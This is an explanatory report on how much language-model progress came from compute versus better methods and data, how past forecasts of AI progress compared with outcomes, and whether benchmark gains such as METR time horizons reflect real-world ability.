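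Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored about 7 points higher on MMLU than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, a model four times as large that was trained with about the same compute.

Gundlach and colleagues list three faults that later researchers found in Kaplan's work: the models were small; the parameter counts left out the embeddings, which make up much of a small model; and every run had the same length of warm-up (the opening stretch of training, when the weights change only slightly). The two recommendations are about equally efficient within the range Kaplan tested, and the difference shows only in larger models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculate in *Algorithmic Progress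 in Language Models* (2024) that the new proportions cut the compute needed for the largest models of 2024 by a factor of two to four.

### Halving every eight months

Changing the proportions is one example of algorithmic progress, which means reaching the same performance with less training compute. ELECTRA is another. BERT learns only from the 15% of tokens it has to recover. Clark and colleagues instead had a small network replace some words with plausible substitutes, such as "cleaned" for "fixed" in "The plumber fixed the sink", and trained ELECTRA to judge whether each word was the original, so it learns from every word. With the same text and model size, ELECTRA beat a small version of BERT on GLUE using about an eighth of the compute. After six hours' training on a single chip, it also beat ELMo, by 74.1 to 71.2, using a thirty-seventh of ELMo's compute, although the two also differed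 in text and fine-tuning.

Ho and colleagues estimated the average pace of such improvements from the perplexities of 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They took Hoffmann's formula and replaced the number of parameters and tokens with "effective" numbers that grow with the publication date:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{b(Y - Y_0)}$$

$Y$ is the year and $Y_0$ a fixed reference year. A newer model then counts as larger than it is and as trained on more text than it was. The values of $a$ and $b$ are the ones that best reproduced the perplexities.

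Since compute is proportional to $N \times D$, the growth rates of effective parameters and effective text add together. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective text every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8. The actual estimate was a doubling every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed to reach a given perplexity fell about 2.7-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

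Ho and colleagues estimate that over the nine years from 2014, better methods reduced the compute needed to reach the same performance about 22,000-fold, while the compute developers used grew about a million-fold. They warn that the first number is an extrapolation, since no comparison in their data shows a reduction of even 10,000-fold.

### If someone had enlarged ELMo

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the sources of that 22,000-fold saving by removing improvements one at a time from a small modern transformer. Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold saving. All the improvements they tested, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, together gave only a 7.9-fold saving, although multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7.

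They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, and the transformers' advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extended both trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, though GPT-4 used far more.

| Change | Saving at 2023 compute | Share of the gain |
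|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| From Kaplan's proportions to Hoffmann's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

Because savings multiply, the shares are shares of the logarithm: log 352 is 72% of log 3,360.

ELMo was an LSTM. Had it been enlarged and trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 4,000 times what it actually used, an early transformer could by these estimates have matched its predictions with 3.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly what GPT-1 used. A model with all the improvements in the table would have needed 3.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, only slightly more than the original ELMo. A larger ELMo would have been better, but each further gain would have taken far more computation than the same gain from a transformer. An LSTM must also process words in order, which wastes much of a modern chip's capacity, and FLOP counts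 don't include this waste.

The exact figures are not very reliable. Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates, where Ho returns to the subject, notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the trend extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have hardly studied how best to scale LSTMs, and that better settings might narrow the gap with transformers. Ho's statistical method attributes only a 7.2-fold saving to the transformer, about 20% of the total, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. But that method assumes that progress depends on the date rather than on scale, so it would miss a gap that widens as models grow. The direction of the result is more certain than the 72% figure, because an earlier comparison on speech also found that transformers gained more from extra compute than LSTMs did.

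### More and better text

Llama 3.1 405B's training text had nearly 20,000 times as many tokens as ELMo's had words. Estimates of compute already account for most of the benefit of this growth, because processing more tokens takes more arithmetic. Better text, however, can improve a model without additional training compute.

Ho and colleagues' method cannot separate the effect of better text from the effect of using the same text better, so some of the progress they call "algorithmic" came from better data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of it did. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter the pages heavily and add text that other models have written specifically for tasks the developers care about. Companies also spend heavily on data. One supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion, according to Gradient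 Updates.

The largest savings in compute come from distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. The gains from ordinary web text look smaller. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older collections were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, while the newest was said to be ten times better. Their total gain of 3,360-fold is smaller than Ho's 22,000-fold by a factor of 6.5, so better text could plausibly explain much of the difference.

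Millidge sees the balance shifting back towards methods, with reinforcement learning and larger changes to network design, but notes that reinforcement learning also depended on data. It began to work once pretrained models were good enough to solve some problems by themselves.

### Training after pretraining, and longer reasoning

The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement therefore came from later training alone. On METR's original tasks, the time horizon rose about fifteenfold, from about 9 minutes for GPT-4o to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. If SemiAnalysis is right, none of that increase came from new pretraining.

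OpenAI's perplexity figures suggest the same, since they hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The blogger thezvi concludes from them that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from reasoning. This conclusion applies to one company at most, and the pattern was partly due to circumstances at the time. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, in the AI newsletter Transformer, recalls reports that larger pretraining runs were no longer worth their cost, and says GPT-4.5 was widely seen as a disappointment.

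In 2025 Ho and Berg estimated that the switch to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, as Gundlach and colleagues report. At 5-fold growth a year, compute takes about 17 months to increase that much. More recently, Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that do not reason at length. By that measure, reasoning accounts for 8 of the 14 points, or 57%. The true share may be lower, because developers now put their best work into reasoning models, so other models are weaker than they could have been.

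These estimates combine the effects of training a model to reason and giving it more computation when it answers. Producing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B uses 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write 2,000 tokens of reasoning. Two thousand such answers would use about as much compute as training ELMo did. Reinforcement learning also teaches models to write longer reasoning, so it is hard to say how much of a higher score comes from better reasoning and how much from longer reasoning.

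By 2026, compute alone was a poor guide to a model's ability. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later training. That limit is a fifth of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, released the year before, though it may not apply to Anthropic's strongest models.

Ho's best guess in Gradient Updates is that better methods and data, later training included, now cut the compute needed for a given ability about 10-fold a year. If compute grows 5-fold a year, methods and data would account for 59% of the combined growth, measured in logarithms as before. Ho's 80% range for the yearly cut is 2-fold to 50-fold, which puts their share between 30% and 71%.

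### Why the credit is hard to divide

Some methods are worth little without compute, and compute is worth more with good methods. Suppose LSTMs and transformers got these invented scores on a test:

| | Little compute | Much compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 20 | 30 |
| Transformer | 22 | 60 |

Adding both the extra compute and the transformer gains 40 points. If the compute comes first, it adds 10 points and the transformer adds 30. If the transformer comes first, it adds only 2 and the compute adds 38. Since neither order is the right one, a common compromise is the Shapley value, which averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. Here it gives compute 24 points and the transformer 16.

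Ho and colleagues applied this method to their fitted formula. They attribute 89% of the improvement in perplexity between a 2016 LSTM and GPT-3 to larger models and more text, and 11% to better methods. Across their analyses, the share for scale ranges from 60% to 95%. Gundlach's 72% for the transformer is compatible with these figures because it is a share of the gains from better methods, not of all progress.

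Measured progress also depends on which older design is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so it shows no progress relative to them. The yearly gain over LSTMs comes from training the same design with more compute, but in a study that tracks efficiency only by date, it would look like the result of a series of new ideas.

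Developers usually changed their methods and enlarged their models at the same time, so few historical comparisons isolate the effect of either. Laboratories also differ in skill, and if the better ones also train the larger models, a formula based only on dates will misjudge the pace. Gradient Updates reports a calculation by Parker Whitfill that, because of this bias, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than Ho's estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of the halving time, at 8, 6 and 7½ months, but argues that they measure different things, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. One of them concerns the cost of running models, not of training them.

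Compute also helps researchers discover better methods. In Gundlach's smallest experiments, the transformer had a modest advantage over LSTMs, so a laboratory that could run nothing larger might have seen little reason to switch.

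## How earlier predictions of language model progress turned out

Enough forecasts of AI progress have now come due that we can check how accurate they were. Some predict a test score, such as the best result on MMLU by a given date. Others predict when AI will gain an ability, such as winning a gold medal in a mathematics contest, or what effect it will have on the world, such as how much AI companies will earn.

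Forecasters badly underestimated language models' test scores in 2021 and 2022 but came fairly close in 2025. They expected mathematical abilities to arrive much later than they did, but were more accurate about when models could do practical jobs such as organising events. They also predicted less revenue, and more propaganda and public concern, than there turned out to be.

### The 2021 contest

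In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best scores that AI would reach on four benchmarks by the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the predictions for June 2022 with the results.

| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
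|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognise actions in videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognise images altered to mislead | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

Forecasters had given almost no chance to models scoring as high as they did on MATH and MMLU. They had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, but models reached that level three years earlier.

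The size of the MATH error depends on a coincidence of timing, however. On 30 June 2022, the day the forecast came due, Google published a score of 50.3% from Minerva, a model with extra training on mathematical text. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the contest had ended a day earlier. One project caused the jump, with no steady rise beforehand that anyone could have tracked.

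Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. But Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate prediction without such limits, also underestimated progress. It had given roughly a 75% chance that the best MATH score would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

Some forecasters did better in the next round. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, which he later graded in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023). The best MATH score rose to 69.6%, and he had given a 41% chance that it would be lower. The MMLU result was also well within his range. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again, with a median forecast of 72.5% in July 2022 compared with GPT-4's score of 86.4%.

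### Experts and superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many topics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities they had assigned to what then happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
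| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same improvements in reasoning helped with both mathematics tests, so these four mistakes are not independent. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

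Across all 38 questions that had come due, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule did well partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. It would also have failed to predict Minerva's result, since the record score on MATH had barely changed in the ten months before.

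### Close on scores in 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters had several years of fast progress to learn from. AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median predictions with the results. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a human expert's solution.

| Benchmark | Task | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
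|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair faults in real programs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Security competition problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs in ordinary software | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. Some respondents had an advantage because they answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. The respondents as a whole were also not typical of AI researchers. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this to happen later forecast the benchmark results slightly more accurately, though the difference could be chance.

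### Are sudden abilities real?

It is unclear whether anyone could have predicted the jump on MATH from smaller models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which models did no better than chance below a certain size and much better above it. On an arithmetic test that included adding three-digit numbers, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply only at 13 billion parameters. They called such abilities emergent and argued that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models.

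Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in a reply the next year, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the jumps mostly come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is $p^{10}$.

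| Accuracy on each token | Chance of ten right in a row |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

On a test of 100 questions that each require ten correct tokens in a row, a model with 50% accuracy per token would probably score zero. So would a model with 30%, although the first model is much better. Raising accuracy per token from 90% to 99% would then increase the score by about 55 points. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the GPT-3 models improved steadily with size. When they used many more test questions, even the small models scored measurably above zero on whole answers.

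This explains why a score can jump while a model improves gradually, but the jump can still matter to users. For example, a bank transfer goes to the wrong account even if nine of the ten digits in the account number are right. Wei and colleagues were therefore right that a model can become useful suddenly, though a better measure would often have given some warning, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued.

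According to its 2023 technical report, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on part of HumanEval, a coding test, before the model was finished. It based the prediction on models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. Such predictions are harder for multiple-choice tests, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2024, because the score also depends on how much probability the model gives each wrong option, and forecasters have to predict that too. For example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and the others 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2 chooses correctly. If it instead gives one wrong option 0.4, it chooses incorrectly, even though the right answer still has 0.3.

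Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size, and found that performance on tests such as MMLU stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even with smoother measures. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning small models on a task makes the jump appear earlier, and that they could use its timing to predict the jump in ordinary models with up to four times the compute.

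Forecasters can therefore predict overall improvement more reliably than when a particular ability will appear, especially one that takes many correct steps. Even knowing exactly how scores grow with model size would not have let them predict the date of the MATH result, because someone also had to decide to train a large model on mathematics.

### Cotra's 24 hours

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, came third in the 2025 survey. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The record was then 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled slightly less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate it would reach just under 19 hours by the end of 2026. Recent growth looked faster, so Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about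 40.

In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Going from 4.8 hours to the forecast 24 hours takes 2.3 doublings, and 1.3 of them seemed to have happened already, so the forecast now implied only one more doubling in ten months. Even at the slow rate in METR's 2025 paper, one doubling every 207 days, 12 hours would grow to 33 by the end of the year. At the faster rate of one every 131 days, it would reach 60.

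This arithmetic depends on an uncertain starting point. If the true horizon was 5.3 hours, the low end of METR's interval, the same two rates lead to 15 and 26 hours, and the January forecast looks reasonable. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally and relied more on what the model had done. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. Outside the suite, agents given very precise requirements had written a web browser and a C compiler, work that would take one person weeks or months.

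In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra guessed that AI agents' time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, partly because long projects are easier to divide than short tasks. A month-long project breaks down into pieces fairly well, while nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people. An agent that can reliably finish 80-hour pieces might then be able to keep going on a project of almost any length. Cotra doubts this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months.

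Both numbers are above the 16 hours that METR could reliably measure in May, so it may never be possible to check them properly. Cotra had already doubted that METR could build enough long tasks in time.

### Ten tasks and a date for everything

In January, Cotra also forecast ten particular abilities, rating five about 80% likely by the end of 2026 and five about 20% likely. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives their status as of 13 August.

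| Field | Likely (80%) | Status | Unlikely (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Organising | A child's birthday party | Unclear | A wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Four minutes with a coherent plot | Close | Ten minutes that could pass for a festival film | Not done |
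| Designing games | A passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | An excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | A paper for a top journal | Disputed |

Cotra judged that abilities were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, with mathematics far ahead and organising and video roughly on time. Whether AI can write a journal paper unaided is disputed. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but critics doubted that they could explain the results well enough. Cotra also noted that tasks that are easy to specify in a forecast tend to be easier for AI, so the list of tasks may overstate progress on ordinary work.

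AI researchers made much worse forecasts in mathematics. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their combined forecast was that AI would be able to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 22 years, or about 2045. AI was doing so within three years, according to Cotra.

The 2023 survey was the third in a series by the research group AI Impacts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first, which surveyed 352 researchers in 2016. Each round asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2061 in the first survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two rounds.

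The 13-year shift is better evidence of a change in researchers' mood than of the true date. Over the same year, forecasts for 32 particular tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The 2047 date is also only one of several incompatible answers experts gave, because the wording of the question greatly affected their forecasts. Researchers asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for set years put it 34 years away. When the question was about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the date was 2116.

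### Revenue, propaganda and Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

Respondents to the AI Digest survey also predicted AI companies' revenue and public concern about technology. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion in December 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

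Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, from August 2021, shows a similar pattern over a longer period. It told a year-by-year story, which Kokotajlo revisited for Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted rising excitement about chatbots in 2023, and training runs that cost over $100 million yet paid for themselves. He also predicted that in 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about running them for longer before they answered, in "bureaucracies" of cooperating copies. This fairly describes reasoning models and teams of agents.

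Kokotajlo wrongly expected developers to train agents on games such as Diplomacy. They used problems in mathematics, coding and web research instead. He thought new factories would ease the chip shortage by 2024, but most of them were late. He also predicted that AI propaganda and censorship would leave political camps with separate internets by 2026. He now calls this prediction mostly wrong, though he says nobody outside the companies can measure such influence well.

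He was most accurate about what the technology made possible and what developers would want from it. Propaganda also depended on what governments and parties chose to do and how people responded.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Some of its authors expected slower progress. Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI programmer was 2030.

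*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in early 2026, finds that measurable progress in 2025 moved at about 65% of the pace predicted in the group's AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, something the scenario places 24 months after its start would take 37 months. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

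The authors got 65% by averaging their results by category, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. A plain average over all the predictions gives 75%. Their grade for coding time horizons depends on which forecast is used, because the graph they first published contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a corrected version. In August 2026 they raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. By then, AI Futures Project counted the scenario's account of a national AI drive in China and its forecast of public attention as misses.

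Meanwhile, Kokotajlo and Lifland kept revising their forecast dates. The table shows the date by which each gave a 50% chance that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The first two rows come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and the last from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
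|---|---|---|
| About January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Both medians moved about two years closer in eight months, but the ranges around them were wide. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance to a date before June 2027 and another 10% to one after October 2070.

Another revision followed in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute a factor of 1.7 to AI in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Their August model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by then. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Outsiders cannot check much of the reason for this change because Anthropic redacted the most important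 evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes that the *AI 2027* scenario is nearly on schedule, arguing that the length of tasks AI can handle in OpenAI's own daily work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implies. It is too early to judge the scenario's central prediction, that AI will take over AI research during 2027.

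### Predictions of a stall

In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Gary Marcus argued that larger models alone would not produce reliable reasoning. He said AI would have to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules as ordinary programs do. A year later GPT-4 nearly doubled GPT-3's score on MMLU, and people have mocked the essay's title since then.

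Marcus wrote in May 2026 that the essay was about the limits of pure scaling, and that he was proved right because much of the recent progress came from symbolic tools such as code interpreters. OpenAI's perplexity figures, which were flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, give some support to the narrower claim about pure scaling. But GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3, and much of its improvement probably came from scale, so the wall was at least further off than the title suggested. The claim about pure scaling is also hard to test, because developers never change only a model's size.

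Claims that progress was slowing appeared again in November 2024, when The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Both reports also described a shift to models that reason for longer, so they concerned the limits of scaling up pretraining and did not predict that progress would stop.

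Many readers took the reports of slowing gains from pretraining to mean that overall progress was slowing too. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, recall a lot of discussion at the time about whether scaling was hitting a wall. The reports were largely right about pretraining, but the broader conclusion proved wrong within weeks, when OpenAI announced o3.

### The forecasts people remember

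People remember Kokotajlo's 2021 essay because so much of it came true. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "He got it all right", then immediately takes that back and lists errors. Few people reread the essays from 2021 that turned out wrong. If 1,000 people each answered five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 31 would get all five right and appear to be skilled forecasters. Luck alone probably doesn't explain Kokotajlo's success, because his predictions were so detailed, but remembering mainly the successful predictions still makes AI seem more predictable than it was. People quote Marcus's title for the opposite reason, because it sounds so wrong.

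The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades all of them a year later, so its record gives a fairer picture than a selection of predictions would. Of the 69 predictions it made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. This 48% success rate is weak evidence of whether the report expected too much or too little progress, because its writers choose how bold to make their predictions.

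## Whether higher test scores mean more ability to do real work

The forecasts that came closest in 2025 were of test scores. Whether those scores matter depends on their validity, meaning how well they reflect the ability people care about. A learner driver can memorise the answers to a theory test and raise their score from 60% to 95% in a week without driving any better. A language model's score can also rise faster than its usefulness, for instance if the test leaves out what makes the real job hard.

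### A constant gap and a widening one

A test can mislead about how much ability a model has, how fast that ability is growing, or both. In an invented example, a model's time horizon on a test quadruples every year.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon on the test | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
| Horizon on real work, constant gap | 7.5 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
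| Horizon on real work, widening gap | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |

In the second row, the test overstates ability eightfold, but its growth curve is exactly right. Eightfold is three doublings, or 18 months of growth, so ability at real work stays 18 months behind the test. In the third row, the growth curve is wrong too, and the delay grows to two and a half years by the end. This widening gap, unlike the constant one in the second row, undermines the use of past growth as a guide, because forecasts that extend the test's curve will be further off every year.

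### Tidy tasks and small samples

METR's time-horizon chart has drawn the most criticism because so many forecasts rely on it. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin starts from five differences between METR's tasks and ordinary work that METR's researchers had already listed. In METR's tasks, a program can score all the work, nobody else is working on the same thing, resources are seldom short, single mistakes rarely do lasting harm, and nothing changes unless the model changes it. Repairing a payroll system differs in most of these ways if colleagues are editing it at the same time and wrong payments are hard to recover.

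METR's researchers had turned such differences into 16 "messiness" factors and used them to score each task that takes a person a minute or more. No model in their 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

The gap is in how often models succeed, not in how fast they improve. In the same paper, Kwa and colleagues found that success had risen about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. That answers part of the objection, but even the messier tasks were fairly tidy. None scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, and the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score at least 9. The similar trends are therefore little evidence about progress on very messy tasks.

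Witkin's other main criticism concerns the human completion times. For HCAST, the set that supplies 97 of the original 170 tasks, METR recruited engineers mainly through its employees' professional network and used 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. It also paid them by the hour, which Witkin says rewarded slowness. But the bonuses he describes rewarded speed. On a task that takes four hours on average, an engineer paid $75 an hour would earn another $75 by taking an extra hour, but a $300 bonus by finishing faster than everyone else.

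Three people per task is a small sample, but in ErnestScribbler's check, errors in the human times hardly changed the doubling time. Contamination could distort the growth curve more. About a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, according to Witkin, and newer models may have seen more of these solutions in training. Nobody has measured how much of the trend this explains.

METR itself found a much larger problem with the human times. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some issues from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. Contractors, like models, start out unfamiliar with the code. METR's horizons are measured in something close to contractor time, so a 12-hour horizon may correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work for someone who knows the program well.

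### Is human time a measure of difficulty?

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise METR's problems but reject its vertical axis, which ranks tasks by how long they take people. The time people take to count the words in a passage depends mostly on the passage's length. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen spent years on "Hallelujah", so songwriting has no sensible place on the chart. Marcus and Davis suspect that one could assemble two reasonable sets of tasks, one averaging 30 seconds and the other 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 would get half of each right. METR's figure of four minutes for GPT-4 would then depend more on the choice of tasks than on GPT-4's ability.

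They are right that a horizon doesn't transfer from one kind of work to another. o3's horizon of an hour and three quarters doesn't mean it can do everything a person can do in that time. But within METR's suite, how long a task takes people does help predict whether a model can solve it. In early 2025 the best models solved nearly all the tasks that take people under four minutes and less than a tenth of those that take over four hours.

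A different but still reasonable set of tasks can give a different rate of growth, as the much shorter doubling time on SWE-bench Verified showed. METR (2026) acknowledges in its account of Time Horizon 1.1 that revising the task suite showed how important it is to define which tasks one wants to measure. Marcus and Davis note that developers have probably put special effort into training data for software. That would make models improve faster at software than at other work, which is a reason not to apply METR's rate to jobs in general.

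The objection to the 50% success threshold matters less for the growth rate. METR's time horizons at 80% success are several times shorter, but they have lengthened at almost the same rate.

### What agents finish inside OpenAI

In fall 2026 two developers published figures on how often agents succeed at the work their own staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An AI classifier judged whether each session succeeded, and the figures exclude unclear cases. Success rates generally rose from January to July. Over half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once.

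A second report in November counted only tasks that agents finished without help. OpenAI reported that the success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks that take four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Agents' success depended more on the kind of work than on the month. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories, from 69% for communication to 43% for building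 research infrastructure. An overall success rate therefore depends heavily on which jobs researchers give the agents.

That mix probably changed during the year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the figures do not isolate changes in capability. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the rise could come partly from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. But researchers who come to trust an agent may also give it harder and vaguer jobs, which would hide some of its improvement.

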